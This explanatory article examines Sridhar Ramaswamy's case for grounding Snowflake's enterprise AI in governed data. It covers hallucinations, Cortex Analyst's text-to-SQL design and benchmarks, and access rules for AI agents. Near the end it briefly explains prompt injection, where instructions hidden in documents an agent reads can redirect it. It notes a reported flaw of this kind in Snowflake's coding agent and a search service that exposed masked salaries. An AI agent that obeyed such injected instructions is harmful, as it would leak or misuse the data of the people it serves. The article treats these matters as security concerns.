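# Sridhar Ramaswamy on trustworthy enterprise AI, data governance and security at Snowflake

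## Ramaswamy's argument and why companies hesitate to rely on language models

Sridhar Ramaswamy is a computer scientist and, since February 2024, the chief executive of Snowflake, an American company that stores and analyses data for other companies. He argues that a business can rely on artificial intelligence (AI) only when the AI answers from data that the business has defined, checked and put under access control. His argument is mainly about large language models ("models" for short), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Snowflake sells what Ramaswamy recommends, so he has a financial stake in persuading people.

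Ramaswamy grew up in southern India, studied at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, took a doctorate in databases at Brown University and then joined the database research group at Bell Labs. As he recounted in Stratechery's *An Interview with Snowflake CEO Sridhar Ramaswamy About Data and AI*, he joined Google in 2003 as an engineer on search advertising and eventually ran its entire advertising and commerce business. He then co-founded Neeva, a subscription search engine without advertisements. Snowflake bought Neeva in May 2023 for its staff's knowledge of search and language models, and Neeva shut down its search engine before the deal went through. Ramaswamy had agreed to stay six months, but in February 2024 he succeeded Frank Slootman as chief executive. A disappointing financial update sent the shares down 20% that day, according to Semafor's *'This stuff needs to become real'*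 (2025).

Snowflake began as a cloud data warehouse, a service where companies store and analyze their sales, finance and customer records. Its founders separated storage from computing power so that two analysts could use the same data at once without waiting for the same machine. Snowflake later let businesses share data with one another. Ramaswamy told the podcast Masters of Scale in 2025 that about 700 of the world's 2,000 largest companies were customers, and that large public companies close their monthly books on the platform. A wrong answer drawn from such data can spread widely before anyone notices it.

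Language models produce wrong answers because of how they work. A model composes text by predicting which words plausibly come next, and nothing in that step checks whether the resulting sentence is true. Engineers call false model output that is presented as fact a hallucination. For example, a summary of a podcast episode about Ramaswamy, written with the help of a model, included the false claim that he had led PyTorch, a machine-learning software project, at Meta. The episode description on Metacast's *Snowflake CEO Sridhar Ramaswamy on Using Data to Create Simple, Reliable AI* (2024) points out the error.

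The usual remedy is grounding, which means making a model answer from identified sources instead of from what it learned in training. The most common method is retrieval-augmented generation. A search system finds the passages in a collection of documents that best match the user's question, and software then gives the model the question and the passages, with an instruction to answer from them. This lowers the risk of fabricated answers but does not remove it, because the search can miss the right passage, the passage can be out of date, and the model can misinterpret what it receives.

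### The 2024 essay

Within two months of taking over, Ramaswamy set out his position in *Hallucinations are the bane of AI-driven insights* (2024), an essay for Fortune. Ramaswamy, who had spent fifteen years working on advertising, argued that a program that picks the next advertisement on a web page is useful even if it is only mostly accurate. But a customer who asks a chatbot for this month's invoice total, or an employee who asks how many days of leave remain, needs the exact number. In such cases, he wrote, "there is no margin for error". A poorly chosen advertisement loses a click, and such errors average out over millions of page views, but a customer who receives a wrong invoice may pay it.

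Ramaswamy's remedy was to adapt methods from search engines, which rank a web page partly by how many other pages link to it and how good those pages are. They also favour sites with a record of reliability, such as government departments or established news organisations. Company documents seldom link to each other in that way, so he proposed that business applications favour the sources that staff most often open, search for or share, and strongly favour those known to be trustworthy, such as training manuals or the human resources database.

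Popularity looks like a weak signal, because a price list that everybody opened last year can easily outrank the one that replaced it last week. Favouring trustworthy sources is sounder, but even with better models, a company has to decide which source is authoritative and keep that decision up to date. This is part of data governance, the rules and records that establish what data means, how good it is and who may use it.

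Ramaswamy then told developers to treat a model as an "interlocutor" and not as a source of truth. The model should interpret the question and phrase the reply, while the facts come from elsewhere. He also cited with approval the many businesses that train models on their own corporate data, but this example fits poorly with his advice. Training on clean data may well improve a model, but the facts it learns are then stored in the model, where they cannot be traced to a document or easily corrected when an invoice changes. Retrieval, which he introduced later in the essay, fits his advice better.

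The next step was to let the software return "I don't know". Search engines are good at resolving ambiguity (a search for "swift" could concern the singer, the programming language or the banking system), but they return something for almost any query, including questions about the economy a century from now. Ramaswamy wanted a layer between the user and the model that checks whether a confident answer is possible. If not, it should notify the user, who can then supply more context.

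Refusing to answer can make a system less useful, as he explained later in 2024 in Sequoia Capital's *Snowflake CEO Sridhar Ramaswamy on Using Data to Create Simple, Reliable AI*. Engineers describe this tradeoff with precision, the share of the answers given that are right, and recall, the share of all answerable questions that get a right answer. Suppose staff ask 100 answerable questions. A system that answers all of them and gets 80 right has a precision and a recall of 80%. If it declines the 30 it is least sure of and gets 66 of the other 70 right, precision rises to 94% and recall drops to 66%. Ramaswamy acknowledged that a system that refuses everything never errs, and said the aim is to stay useful while being precise. The essay did not explain how the layer would work out its own confidence, which is the hard part. In Cortex Analyst, its product for questions about databases, Snowflake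 later relied partly on lists of vetted questions, including some the product should refuse.

Ramaswamy's last demand was that an application show its sources, so that users can see where a statement came from and decide whether to believe it. He closed by conceding that building applications that make very few mistakes would remain difficult "despite every effort", and that business users would need an educated scepticism. This concession is hard to reconcile with a task like invoicing, which allows no error. The most consistent reading is that some questions should go to a system that looks up the exact figure, and the model should only word the reply.

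Ramaswamy had followed the advice about sources at Neeva before he wrote it down. In early 2023 Neeva launched a search engine that used retrieval-augmented generation over its own index of six to eight billion web pages. He told Stratechery's Ben Thompson that his team saw ChatGPT hallucinating and decided that Neeva needed cited answers. The team adapted fairly small models, with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to summarise pages and write those answers, because larger models would have cost too much at the scale of web traffic. After Snowflake bought Neeva, the same people built its Cortex Search service, which finds passages in a company's documents so that answers can cite them.

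A citation lets the reader check an answer but does not make the answer correct, and a busy employee may never click the citation.

### Why customers hold back

Ramaswamy's account of why companies hesitate comes from customers. He had met hundreds of them by the time of his interview with Sequoia, a friendly setting because the firm had invested in Neeva. The first problem he raises is errors. He said he tells people that they have "no business believing the raw output of a language model for anything", because a model by itself cannot tell truth from falsehood or recognise authority. Even at 75% accuracy, he added, one answer in four is wrong, and the business user has no way of knowing which one.

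Companies also hesitate because of the work involved. A company that builds a chatbot for its own documents from separate parts has to bring the data into cloud storage, recreate the lists of who may see what, index the documents for search, choose a model and write the code that routes each question. Ramaswamy claimed that 99.9% of Snowflake's customers do not want to do this, though the figure is a sales claim, not a measurement. The work also continues after launch. A model's output can change sharply when someone adds a full stop to the instructions, so a team needs a fixed set of test questions to run again after every change. He complained that people who would never release ordinary software untested forget to test their chatbots. Pat Grady, one of the two interviewers, had heard something similar from people building with AI, who were delighted for a couple of weeks and then faced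 months of awkward cases that the system could not handle.

Grady also raised the fear that data sent to a company such as OpenAI might leak into its models. Ramaswamy replied that a customer's existing access rules carry over to Snowflake's AI and that Snowflake never trains shared models on customers' data. He himself spoke more generally of the "risk about data and security" in do-it-yourself projects. He was more specific on Masters of Scale when discussing DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its model. Anything typed into DeepSeek's own app goes to servers in China, and he accepted that sending business data there is a bad idea. Snowflake runs the downloaded model on its own systems, which avoids that particular problem.

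Some of the hesitation he described is confusion. In May 2025 he told Semafor that too many executives were still "shopping for AI", like someone who enjoys buying something online and then wonders whether to return it. He expected companies to adopt AI in a "slow and steady" way, starting with simple applications that show their value. On Masters of Scale he called separating reality from hype the biggest challenge facing business leaders. He partly blamed the AI industry for "not talking about hallucination rates" and not explaining what makes a product suitable for a large company.

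The complaint about hallucination rates went too far as a statement about the whole industry. OpenAI's April 2025 system card, the safety and testing document issued with its new models, gave hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on a set of questions about public figures. Since 2023, the company Vectara had also kept a public ranking of models by how often they add unsupported statements when summarising a document. But buyers could not find a rate that applied to their own invoices, and a model's record on questions about celebrities is weak evidence of how well it will read a finance department's tables.

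Ramaswamy's later position addresses that gap better than his complaint did. In *Snowflake CEO* (2025), a set of predictions published in Fortune that December, he expected companies to insist on measuring the accuracy of AI systems with field-specific tests before using them widely. His example was asking how much revenue the company made yesterday. A customer can run such a test without waiting for a model developer to publish anything.

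All these reasons come from Ramaswamy, whose company sells something to address each of them. He didn't say how many customers held back for which reason, and the people he met had mostly bought from Snowflake already. In his December 2025 essay, he wrote that employees who pick their own free AI tools would remain the main driver of adoption in companies, with formal policies catching up afterwards. So many employees use AI without the hesitation felt by the people who sign contracts and answer for the accounts. This makes the worry about data more pressing, since an employee can paste a customer list into a chatbot that the company never approved.

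### From chatbots to agents

The 2024 essay was about software that answers questions. Over the next two years, Ramaswamy applied the same reasoning to AI agents, models that plan steps and use tools, such as database queries, to carry out a task. At first he was wary of the term "agentic AI". On Masters of Scale, he called it vastly misused and described friends who build search indexes and say that they are "powering agentic AI". His own example was a modest one, a bank's agent that looks up which shares a client owns, fetches more information about each company, searches the past three days of news, selects the items worth mentioning and writes a report.

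Even in that small case, an early mistake affects the later steps. If the agent reads the wrong table of holdings, the news search, the selection and the report will all concern the wrong companies, even if it does each of those steps correctly.

By 2026 Ramaswamy was concerned about coordination between agents as well as the reliability of single answers. In a March post, Snowflake's *Powering the Era of the Agentic Enterprise* (2026), he wrote that companies were deploying agents that lacked shared context and governance, which made them hard to trust. He proposed a "control plane", a layer of software that determines whether an action should happen, under which policy, and when a person has to judge. At Snowflake's June conference, as Hwang (2026) reported, he gave the example of a finance agent and a supply-chain agent making conflicting decisions. He also presented the purchase of Natoma,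 which connects AI to other applications, as a way to extend Snowflake's governance from data to what the AI does with it.

Ramaswamy put his argument most briefly in November 2026, when he said that an agent that acts on a business has to know "what the data means, which data to trust, and what it's allowed to do". Dotson (2026), in *Snowflake expands agentic AI platform with business context and governance tools*, reported the remark along with the products that Snowflake announced that day. One of them, Business Ontology, lets a company record approved definitions for use across the organisation. Without shared definitions, two agents can give incompatible answers to the same question even when both work from accurate data and neither hallucinates. For example, one may count revenue when a customer signs and the other when the customer pays. Business Ontology was still in private preview,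 open only to selected customers. Snowflake also expanded Cortex AI Gateway, a central point for monitoring and controlling agents, which it had introduced in July.

The formula keeps the 2024 essay's point about ranking sources, now worded as which data to trust, and adds what the data means and who has permission to use it. The essay covered little about meaning beyond the ambiguity of a search term, and nothing about permission, which matters much more for software that can issue a refund than for a chatbot that quotes a training manual. The formula leaves out saying "I don't know", though the March post includes a similar rule that some decisions go to a person.

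### Snowflake's stake in the argument

Snowflake records revenue when customers run computations, so it earns more from an agent that queries governed data all day than from an analyst who does so twice a week. Ramaswamy defended this to Fortune (2024) as "a very aligned business model", in which customers pay only for what they use. When Thompson said that badly written queries can run up enormous bills, Ramaswamy replied that inefficient computation is "a ticking time bomb", because the customer will find out and be upset. That is a fair reason not to waste customers' money, but it gives Snowflake no reason to advise anyone to keep less data on its platform.

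Snowflake had revenue of $1.74 billion in the quarter it reported on 2 December 2026, up 43% from a year earlier, and a net loss of $228.8 million, according to *Snowflake's shares surge as strong revenue growth and guidance outweigh earnings miss* (Wheatley, 2026). Its agent for programmers, CoCo, had more than 12,100 accounts, and CoWork, its agent for office workers, had 8,500. Ramaswamy told analysts that customers who get value from their data move more of it into Snowflake, which increases use of the AI products and in turn creates more demand. These results show that companies are buying the products, but they don't measure whether the answers are right.

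His view of models also suits Snowflake's business. In June 2026 he said that a model does not set a company apart, because competitors can use the same one, and that AI delivers value when a company combines it with its own data. He had already said on Masters of Scale that capable free models make the data in Snowflake more valuable and the companies that make models less valuable. He now considers those companies a bigger competitive threat than anyone else in technology, according to the summary of a 2026 podcast episode, NBIM's *Snowflake CEO*.

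Thompson, who has interviewed the chief executives of Snowflake and its closest competitor, Databricks, called the companies bitter rivals but noted how similar their long-term views of the AI opportunity are. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since both sell platforms for company data and both gain if buyers conclude that data is what matters. But it undercuts Ramaswamy's claim in his March post that Snowflake is "uniquely positioned" to supply what agents need. He was more guarded at the June conference, where, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), he conceded that nobody can yet fully know how models, applications and data platforms will fit together.

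Ramaswamy has a commercial interest in this argument, but its core does not depend on who makes it. A model cannot report an invoice total that it has never seen. If a company has two definitions of revenue and has written down neither, a more capable model may guess better which one the questioner meant, but it is still guessing. Permissions are an even clearer case. The company has to decide whether a payroll clerk may see the directors' salaries, and even a very capable model cannot discover a decision that nobody has made. Ramaswamy also insisted on cited answers at Neeva, before he had a data platform to sell.

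In *Snowflake Summit 2026* (2026), analysts at Forrester agreed that agents need trusted, governed data, but told buyers to separate vision from execution and to compare Snowflake with the alternatives. A company could accept that it needs governed data and meet that need with Databricks or its own engineers instead of Snowflake.

The claim about meaning is the most vulnerable to future progress, because capable models may learn to infer a company's definitions from its old reports and queries, leaving less for people to write by hand. It is also the easiest claim to test, by asking the same model the same questions with and without written definitions and counting the correct answers.

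## Cortex Analyst: answering questions from company databases

Cortex Analyst is the Snowflake service that turns a plain-language question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Researchers call this task "text-to-SQL". Ramaswamy told Sequoia Capital that Cortex Analyst was probably the hardest product the company had designed and launched. It is also a good test of his argument, because somebody can check the figure a query returns.

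Cortex Analyst works on structured data, meaning data in rows and columns, according to Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst* documentation. In the Stratechery transcript, Ramaswamy calls it a product for unstructured data, such as documents. This is probably a slip or a transcription error, since he also describes Snowflake's work on a product that writes SQL.

### Why the task is hard

A database's schema lists its tables and columns. A model can get column names from the schema, but often not what the business means by them. Ramaswamy told Sequoia Capital that some column names mean the opposite of what they suggest. He said some large customers have 200,000 tables, and estimated that tens of thousands of those contain the word "revenue", which doesn't always mean the same thing. He said the chance that even the best model would understand an arbitrary schema is "close to zero".

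Snowflake's *Overview of semantic views* gives the typical example of a column called "amt_ttl_pre_dsc" that holds gross revenue. A model that infers this correctly still has to work out net revenue, which in the same example means gross revenue after discounts. Suppose a shop takes three orders of $100, $200 and $100, with discounts of 10%, nothing and 50%. Applying each discount to its own order gives net revenue of $340. A query that applies the average discount of 20% to the $400 total gives $320. Both queries run without an error and return a believable figure.

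### From question to query

Snowflake addresses this with a semantic model, a written description of what the tables, columns and measures mean to the business. A company's data team specifies which column holds gross revenue, how to calculate net revenue and which other words people use for it. The team can also leave out confusing columns, such as three older versions of the sales figure. In an example from Snowflake (2024), the semantic model defines "North America" as the United States, Canada and Mexico, and a query counts as correct only if it uses exactly those countries. The first semantic models were text files, but the current form, the semantic view, is stored in the database.

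*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, explains why such a layer helps. Translating any sentence into SQL is ill-posed because one sentence can correspond to many queries. Matching the sentence to a list of defined measures is a much narrower task, and software can then convert the match into SQL.

Cortex Analyst decides whether to answer a question before working out how. Ramaswamy treats these as separate problems that can go to separate models. In the design that Snowflake (2024) published, a classifier sorts questions by type and passes only those that are unambiguous and that SQL can answer. "What was the best product last year?" is rejected as ambiguous if the semantic model has several measures of "best". The user then gets a list of similar questions that the product can answer. The documentation matches this account and also rules out broad requests such as "What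 trends do you observe?"

The next step collects what the model needs to write the query. The software checks whether the question involves a ranking or a comparison over time, and adds instructions for that type of question. It also looks up how values are written in the database, since a user may type "USA" where the table has "United States of America".

In the 2024 design, several models then drafted one query each against a simplified version of the tables, and software converted the drafts to fit the real tables. Snowflake's SQL compiler checked each draft and sent errors back to a model for correction. A final model produced the finished query from the corrected drafts. The compiler catches references to columns that don't exist, but not the use of the wrong revenue column. The finished query runs under the company's existing access rules.

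A data team can also store a question with a query that an analyst has checked, and Cortex Analyst uses that query as a guide when somebody asks something similar. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* has optional fields for who checked the query and when, and the response records which stored query the product used. Analysts can miss errors, and Snowflake warns that a wrong stored query can make other answers worse.

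Ramaswamy told Stratechery that the store also holds negative examples, questions that the product should not answer. He said one of the first things people ask a chatbot is what their revenue will be in 15 years. Snowflake's documentation for the store, however, describes only questions with correct queries. Companies instead specify which questions to refuse in written instructions for sorting questions. Snowflake's *Custom instructions in Cortex Analyst* gives the example of rejecting all questions about users and referring people to their administrator. Companies have been able to put such instructions in a semantic view since January 2026, according to Snowflake's *Specifying custom instructions in semantic views* (2026).

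### The 45% and 90% figures

In a 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital, Ramaswamy said that GPT-4 "out of the box" was about 45% reliable at answering questions about company data. He said Snowflake was "well in the 90s" and moving quickly towards 99%, but acknowledged that Snowflake had restricted the domain to achieve this reliability.

Snowflake's August 2024 evaluation gives slightly different numbers. Snowflake staff wrote 150 questions on topics such as sales, marketing and finance, ranging from simple lists to trends over time. GPT-4o, answering from a single prompt, got 51% right, and Cortex Analyst got more than 90%. An unnamed commercial rival came about 14% behind, but Snowflake did not say whether it meant percentage points. The company described Cortex Analyst as "nearly 2x as accurate" as GPT-4o, although 90 divided by 51 is about 1.8.

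The scoring was more generous than in most academic tests, which usually accept a single answer. Snowflake ran each question through several models, and people picked out every query that answered it correctly. A new query passed if its columns matched one of these closely enough. Accepting several answers makes sense, because "Do we sell twice as many toys as books?" can be answered with a yes or with the two sales figures, but Snowflake's staff also decided how close a match had to be.

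Snowflake published five of the questions with the competing queries, and GPT-4o failed four of the five. Snowflake attributed only one of those failures to a missing definition. The task was to rank product lines by forecast accuracy, which the semantic model defined as the average gap between forecast and actual revenue. GPT-4o, which did not have that definition, used the percentage gap instead. If books sell $100 against a forecast of $110, and toys sell $1,000 against a forecast of $1,050, books have the better forecast by dollar gap and toys by percentage gap.

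Its other three failures had different causes. It picked the wrong year for Christmas Day, it compared each day with the previous row even though some days might be missing, and it filtered the data to the requested dates before calculating a rolling maximum. A better language model could avoid all three without a semantic model. Snowflake's own accepted answer to the rolling-maximum question also counts rows instead of days, so it would also be wrong if days were missing.

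The two systems in the test therefore differed in two ways. Cortex Analyst had the company's definitions and a longer process with several models and error checking, while GPT-4o had no definitions and only one attempt. Cortex Analyst worked much better, but the test did not measure how much of the gain came from the definitions.

All the data also sat in one wide table prepared in advance, whereas Ramaswamy's example had 200,000 tables. In a later test on questions that draw on several linked tables, Snowflake reported scores of 92% for Cortex Analyst, about 73% for rival products and 55% for GPT-4o. This partly answers the objection, though these tables still followed a standard layout.

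A company's test on a restricted domain can show that a method works when the tables are tidy and the definitions are good, but another company cannot use the result to predict its own error rate. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) describes the related danger of tuning the definitions to the test questions, which raises the score without making the system better at anything else.

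Customers can now run their own test, as Ramaswamy later recommended. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst evaluations* describes a tool that temporarily removes selected checked queries from a semantic view, asks Cortex Analyst the questions they answer, and compares its results with theirs. The same question can produce a different query each time, so Snowflake advises running the test several times to learn the normal range of results. Every question in the test has a known answer, so it does not show whether Cortex Analyst refuses the questions it should.

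### Tests by others

Academic tests on realistic databases gave much lower scores at first. The tasks in *Spider 2.0* are modelled on company databases and often need queries of more than 100 lines. An agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of them, compared with 91.2% on the original Spider test, which has simpler databases. Newer models do better. In Interfaze's 2026 table for a lighter version of the test, *Spider-2.0-Lite*, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 50.6%, just behind Interfaze's own product. Google reported 80% for its Gemini-SQL2 system and about 73% for GPT-5.5 on BIRD, another widely used test, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*.

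Many of the official answers used to calculate these scores are wrong, so a model's true accuracy may be higher or lower than its score. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the BIRD examples and 62.8% of the examples from a Snowflake-based version of Spider 2.0. Correcting the BIRD answers moved systems by up to nine places in the ranking.

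Most tests that compare the same models with and without written definitions come from companies that sell tools for writing those definitions. Cube, one such company, put 100 questions about a retail database to Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and reported the results in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026). Each model answered once from the schema alone and once with a four-kilobyte document of business definitions (about two pages). According to *GROUND* (2026), the document raised accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points, and the three models performed about equally well with it. This is better evidence for Ramaswamy's claim than Snowflake's evaluation, because Cube changed only the definitions.

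dbt Labs, which sells a similar product, found a smaller gain on data that it had already reorganised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 90.0% when writing SQL directly to 98.2% when using dbt's definitions, and GPT-5.3-Codex went from 84.1% to 100%. The test had only 11 questions, which the models answered many times over. Three of the 11 needed links between tables that the definitions could not express, and dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* gives a score of zero on those until somebody did extra modelling work. Direct SQL could at least attempt them.

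Failures with definitions were usually refusals, while a model writing its own SQL usually failed by returning a wrong number with full confidence.

### What refusing is worth

The difference matters because users can tell when a system refuses to answer, but not when its number is wrong. If a system with the 75% accuracy that Ramaswamy considers too low answers all of 100 answerable questions, its precision and recall are both 75%, and 25 of its answers are wrong. The cautious system described earlier answers only 70 questions and gets 66 right, so 4 of its answers are wrong.

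The cautious system gives 9 fewer right answers and 21 fewer wrong ones. If a refusal neither helps nor harms the user, the cautious system is better whenever a wrong answer does more than 9/21, or about 43%, as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong figure in the monthly accounts easily does that much harm, but one in a brainstorming session may not. Caution is also less useful if each refusal sends the user to a busy analyst.

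But this works only if the system declines the right questions. If it refused 30 at random, it would get about 52 of the other 70 right, so precision would stay at about 75% and recall would fall to about 52%. Definitions help only partly. In *GROUND*'s tests, whether a model noticed that a question used an undefined measure and chose to ask about it still depended on how capable the model was. In *Building with Snowflake Cortex Analyst*, a developer describes expecting correct answers to be the hard part, but finding it harder to decide what the product should not answer.

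Accuracy matters more when agents chain answers together. If an agent takes five independent steps and each is 95% reliable, all five succeed only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). For all five to succeed 95% of the time, each step must be about 99% reliable, which is Ramaswamy's target for Cortex Analyst. In practice, steps are seldom independent. A later step may catch an earlier mistake, but a wrong definition of revenue causes errors in every step that uses it.

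WHOOP, which makes fitness trackers, had this problem when it connected agents to its tables. The tables were already well governed, but the agents still hallucinated and gave conflicting figures. One of its analysts said in dbt Labs' *How WHOOP gives AI the business context to deliver trusted answers* that "one bad metric" can quickly cascade into thousands of wrong answers. WHOOP has since built more than 80 semantic views in Snowflake. This is a customer story on a supplier's website, and it gives no error rates from before or after the change.

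### Do stronger models make the definitions unnecessary?

Models have improved a great deal since Snowflake's 2024 test. Ganz and Perigaud (2026) acknowledge this in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, although they work for dbt Labs, and write that companies get real value from models that write SQL directly. In 2024, Snowflake hid the real tables from the models because complex schemas confused them. It now lets its agents write SQL for those tables directly, though the agents still read the definitions.

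Cube goes further and claims that switching to a stronger model "will not recover the gap" left by missing definitions. Its test cannot establish that, because it covered only three models of roughly the same generation. Other evidence suggests that software can work out much of the missing information by itself. Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark*, reported that a system that automatically examines the database answered dbt's 11 questions correctly in all 220 attempts, without anyone writing the definitions by hand. Direct SQL on the unprepared tables scored 64.5%. However, Muller-Molina was also promoting a product, and 11 questions about one insurance database are a small sample.

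Snowflake sells a similar tool, Semantic View Autopilot, which drafts definitions from a company's past queries. Snowflake says that if the company launches a "Pro" subscription and people start to filter for it, the tool proposes adding it to the semantic view.

The best reply is still that a model cannot infer a private definition that nobody has recorded. Past queries record only what people did. If two departments have always counted revenue differently, the query history contains both versions, and the company still has to choose one. If the finance director changed a definition this morning, no past query contains it. So stronger models will probably do most of the writing of semantic models, leaving people to decide on the definitions.

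The current form of this reply is Business Ontology, a feature for company-wide definitions that Snowflake announced in November 2026. It builds on semantic views. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), reporting for the Korean news site iNews24, described how it is meant to work. The responsible department approves a term's meaning, the approved term is linked to the relevant data and calculation method, and every agent and analysis tool then uses it. Christian Kleinerman, Snowflake's head of product, said the aim was to reduce wrong answers caused by AI not understanding a company's business.

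The approval step leaves the decision to people with the authority to make it, but it does not resolve disputes between departments over who defines "revenue". Business Ontology launched in private preview, with a public preview due "soon" according to Dotson, so most customers cannot yet test whether shared definitions make their agents' answers more accurate.

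## Permissions and privacy when people and AI agents use company data

Written definitions help an agent calculate the right figure, but they do not determine who should see it. An agent can calculate an average salary correctly and still show it to someone who should not have it. Companies that use Snowflake control access by granting it through roles, then hiding individual rows or masking individual columns.

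### Roles, rows and columns

Under role-based access control, a company grants permissions to a role, such as "payroll analyst", and assigns that role to people or agents. In Investment Reports' *Sridhar Ramaswamy* (2025), Ramaswamy said that when employees change department or leave, "their privileges update automatically". This happens only after someone, or the company's staff directory, changes their roles, but administrators don't have to revise permissions table by table.

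A role often gives access to a whole table, which is more than many people need. A row access policy is a rule that the database checks for each row while it runs a query. Ramaswamy gave the example of a regional manager in Spain who can see only her own territory. According to Snowflake's *Understanding row access policies*, the rule can look up a separate list of who may see what, and it can apply even to the table's owner. A masking policy leaves the row in place but replaces the value in one column, for example with asterisks, unless the user's role is on an approved list.

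Suppose a payroll analyst and the sales manager for Spain both ask CoWork, "What is the average salary in sales?" The company has four employees.

| Employee | Team | Payroll analyst sees | Sales manager for Spain sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sales, Spain | €40,000 | Name, masked salary |
| Luis | Sales, Spain | €50,000 | Name, masked salary |
| Marie | Sales, France | €60,000 | Nothing |
| Jonas | Finance, Germany | €70,000 | Nothing |

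Each request starts with a login that identifies the person. Snowflake's *Access control and authentication* explains that the agent uses the role specified in the request, or the person's default role if the request doesn't specify one. The agent can use only the tools available to that role. Until September 2026, a single inaccessible tool made the whole request fail, but Snowflake now shows a warning and lets the agent continue with the other tools.

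Cortex Analyst then writes a query, which may be the same for both people, and the database applies the row rule and the mask when it runs the query. The payroll analyst gets €50,000. The sales manager's query finds two people but no salaries, so it returns no average. The model writes its reply after this step and never receives the hidden salaries, so a cleverly worded question cannot make it reveal them.

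Access rules can also make an answer misleading. If the company let the manager see her own team's pay, the same query would return €45,000, which is right for Spain but wrong for the whole sales department. If the mask replaced salaries with zeros instead of blanks, the average would be zero. A careful reply would include a note that it covers only the records this person may see.

### Bringing the model to the data

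Ramaswamy argues for running AI inside Snowflake because these rules already apply there. A company that copies documents into a separate index has to rebuild the access lists and keep them current. If the personnel department restricts a folder next month, somebody has to remember to restrict the copy. Ramaswamy told Sequoia Capital that inside Snowflake, "whatever governance you've had before works out of the box". He later told Investment Reports that a chatbot built with two commands inherits exactly the same row rules. Snowflake's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise Starts with the Data* (2026) repeats the argument that each extra copy brings more policies to duplicate, monitor and reconcile.

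The salary example supports him because Cortex Analyst queries the protected table itself. Document search has worked differently, because Cortex Search builds its own index of the text. Snowflake's *Cortex Search* documentation states that searches run with "owner's rights", which means they use the permissions of the role that created the index rather than those of the person asking.

*Unexpected behavior in Snowflake's Cortex AI* (2025), by the security company Cyera, shows that a user who saw only masked salaries in a table could get the real ones from a search service that an administrator had built on it. Cyera sells tools for finding such exposures, but Snowflake's documentation confirms that the service runs with its owner's rights, not the asker's. Owner's rights let an administrator open a few columns to search without opening the whole table, but they are dangerous when the administrator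 assumes that the asker's permissions still apply.

Snowflake responded by clarifying its documentation and planning further changes. In one Snowflake tutorial, developers pass the user's role to the search service as a filter, which is close to the work Ramaswamy said customers would avoid. On 17 November 2026, Snowflake announced in *All release notes* a setting that makes a search service apply the row and masking rules of its source table to each person. The setting is in public preview, and Snowflake advises in *Preview features* against using preview features with production data. Ramaswamy's 2024 claim therefore did not hold for document search by default, and the setting that would make it hold is not yet ready for live payroll records.

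Databricks has had to fix the same kind of gap. In April 2026 it began applying certain row filters and masks according to who runs a query, even when the query reaches the table through a view (a saved query that people use like a table). Before that, it applied them according to who owned the view, according to Databricks' *Upcoming change to ABAC policy evaluation for tables accessed through views*.

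Finished reports can also expose data to people who don't have permission to see it. Since November, CoWork users have been able to publish reports that colleagues can open without access to the source tables, a feature still in public preview. If the payroll analyst publishes a salary report this way and shares it with the sales manager, the manager sees the salaries. People could always email a spreadsheet, but an agent produces such a report much faster. CoWork's new interactive maps are safer in this respect, because a map based on a query reruns the query with the viewer's permissions.

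### The promise on training data

Ramaswamy has promised never to train shared models on customers' data, and Snowflake's AI terms, last updated in December 2025, make that promise contractually binding. They bar the company from using customers' data, prompts or AI replies to train or fine-tune any model it offers to others. Snowflake may use some prompts and replies to improve its products after combining and anonymising them. Since it can't train shared models on them, this presumably means work such as finding out which kinds of question fail.

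The terms cover only generally available features, and preview features have separate terms. Customers also have to rely largely on Snowflake's word that it complies. Snowflake says it generally trains its own models on public, licensed and synthetic data, but it keeps the exact datasets confidential.

Many customers use another company's model inside Snowflake, and Snowflake has changed how it describes the handling of their data. In an earlier FAQ, the company said that customer data did not go to any outside model developer unless the customer chose OpenAI models hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In the January 2026 version, Snowflake (2026) dropped that statement and said instead that data stays within the "Snowflake Security Boundary", with no exception for models licensed from others. The change does not show that developers receive customers' data. But Snowflake leaves the definition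 of the boundary to the customer's contract, so a bank would have to check its contract to learn whether an outside developer can read its prompts.

Using an outside model also means accepting its provider's conditions, although these do not reduce Snowflake's own obligations. Snowflake's *OpenAI Use Policy* (2026) requires customers who build a chatbot on OpenAI's models to restrict it by topic or ground it in trusted documents, and to limit access to their own staff or to people who log in. Snowflake can suspend a feature if the customer breaks such conditions.

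These promises cover models that run as part of Snowflake's service. If a company connects an outside assistant such as ChatGPT to its Snowflake data, the access rules still limit which records the assistant receives, but what happens to those records afterwards depends on the company's agreement with the assistant's supplier.

### Agents with broad roles

The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *When your Snowflake AI agent can query everything you can query* makes the main objection to relying on these rules, which is that an agent with a broad role can reach everything the role can. Staff often hold broader roles than their jobs require, because narrowing them takes time and cooperation. This does little harm while people write each query deliberately, but an agent under the same role can run many queries with nobody watching. If a company builds an agent to analyse product use but its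 role can also read personnel records, the agent will answer questions about those too.

Permission to read data also does not make every use of it appropriate. Suppose the payroll analyst is allowed to read salaries and sick-leave records, and asks an agent to propose bonuses. The agent could rank staff partly by their sick leave without breaking any access rule. Company policy may forbid that, and the law may too in some countries, but a rule about who can read a table does not prevent it. Snowflake's AI terms leave the customer responsible for such decisions.

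Prompt injection makes a broad role more dangerous. In this kind of attack, instructions are hidden in text that an agent reads, such as a web page, a support ticket or a PDF. A model receives both its user's request and a document's contents as text, and it cannot reliably identify which instructions come from someone entitled to give them. The security firm PromptArmor found a prompt injection flaw in Snowflake's coding agent in early 2026, and Snowflake fixed it.

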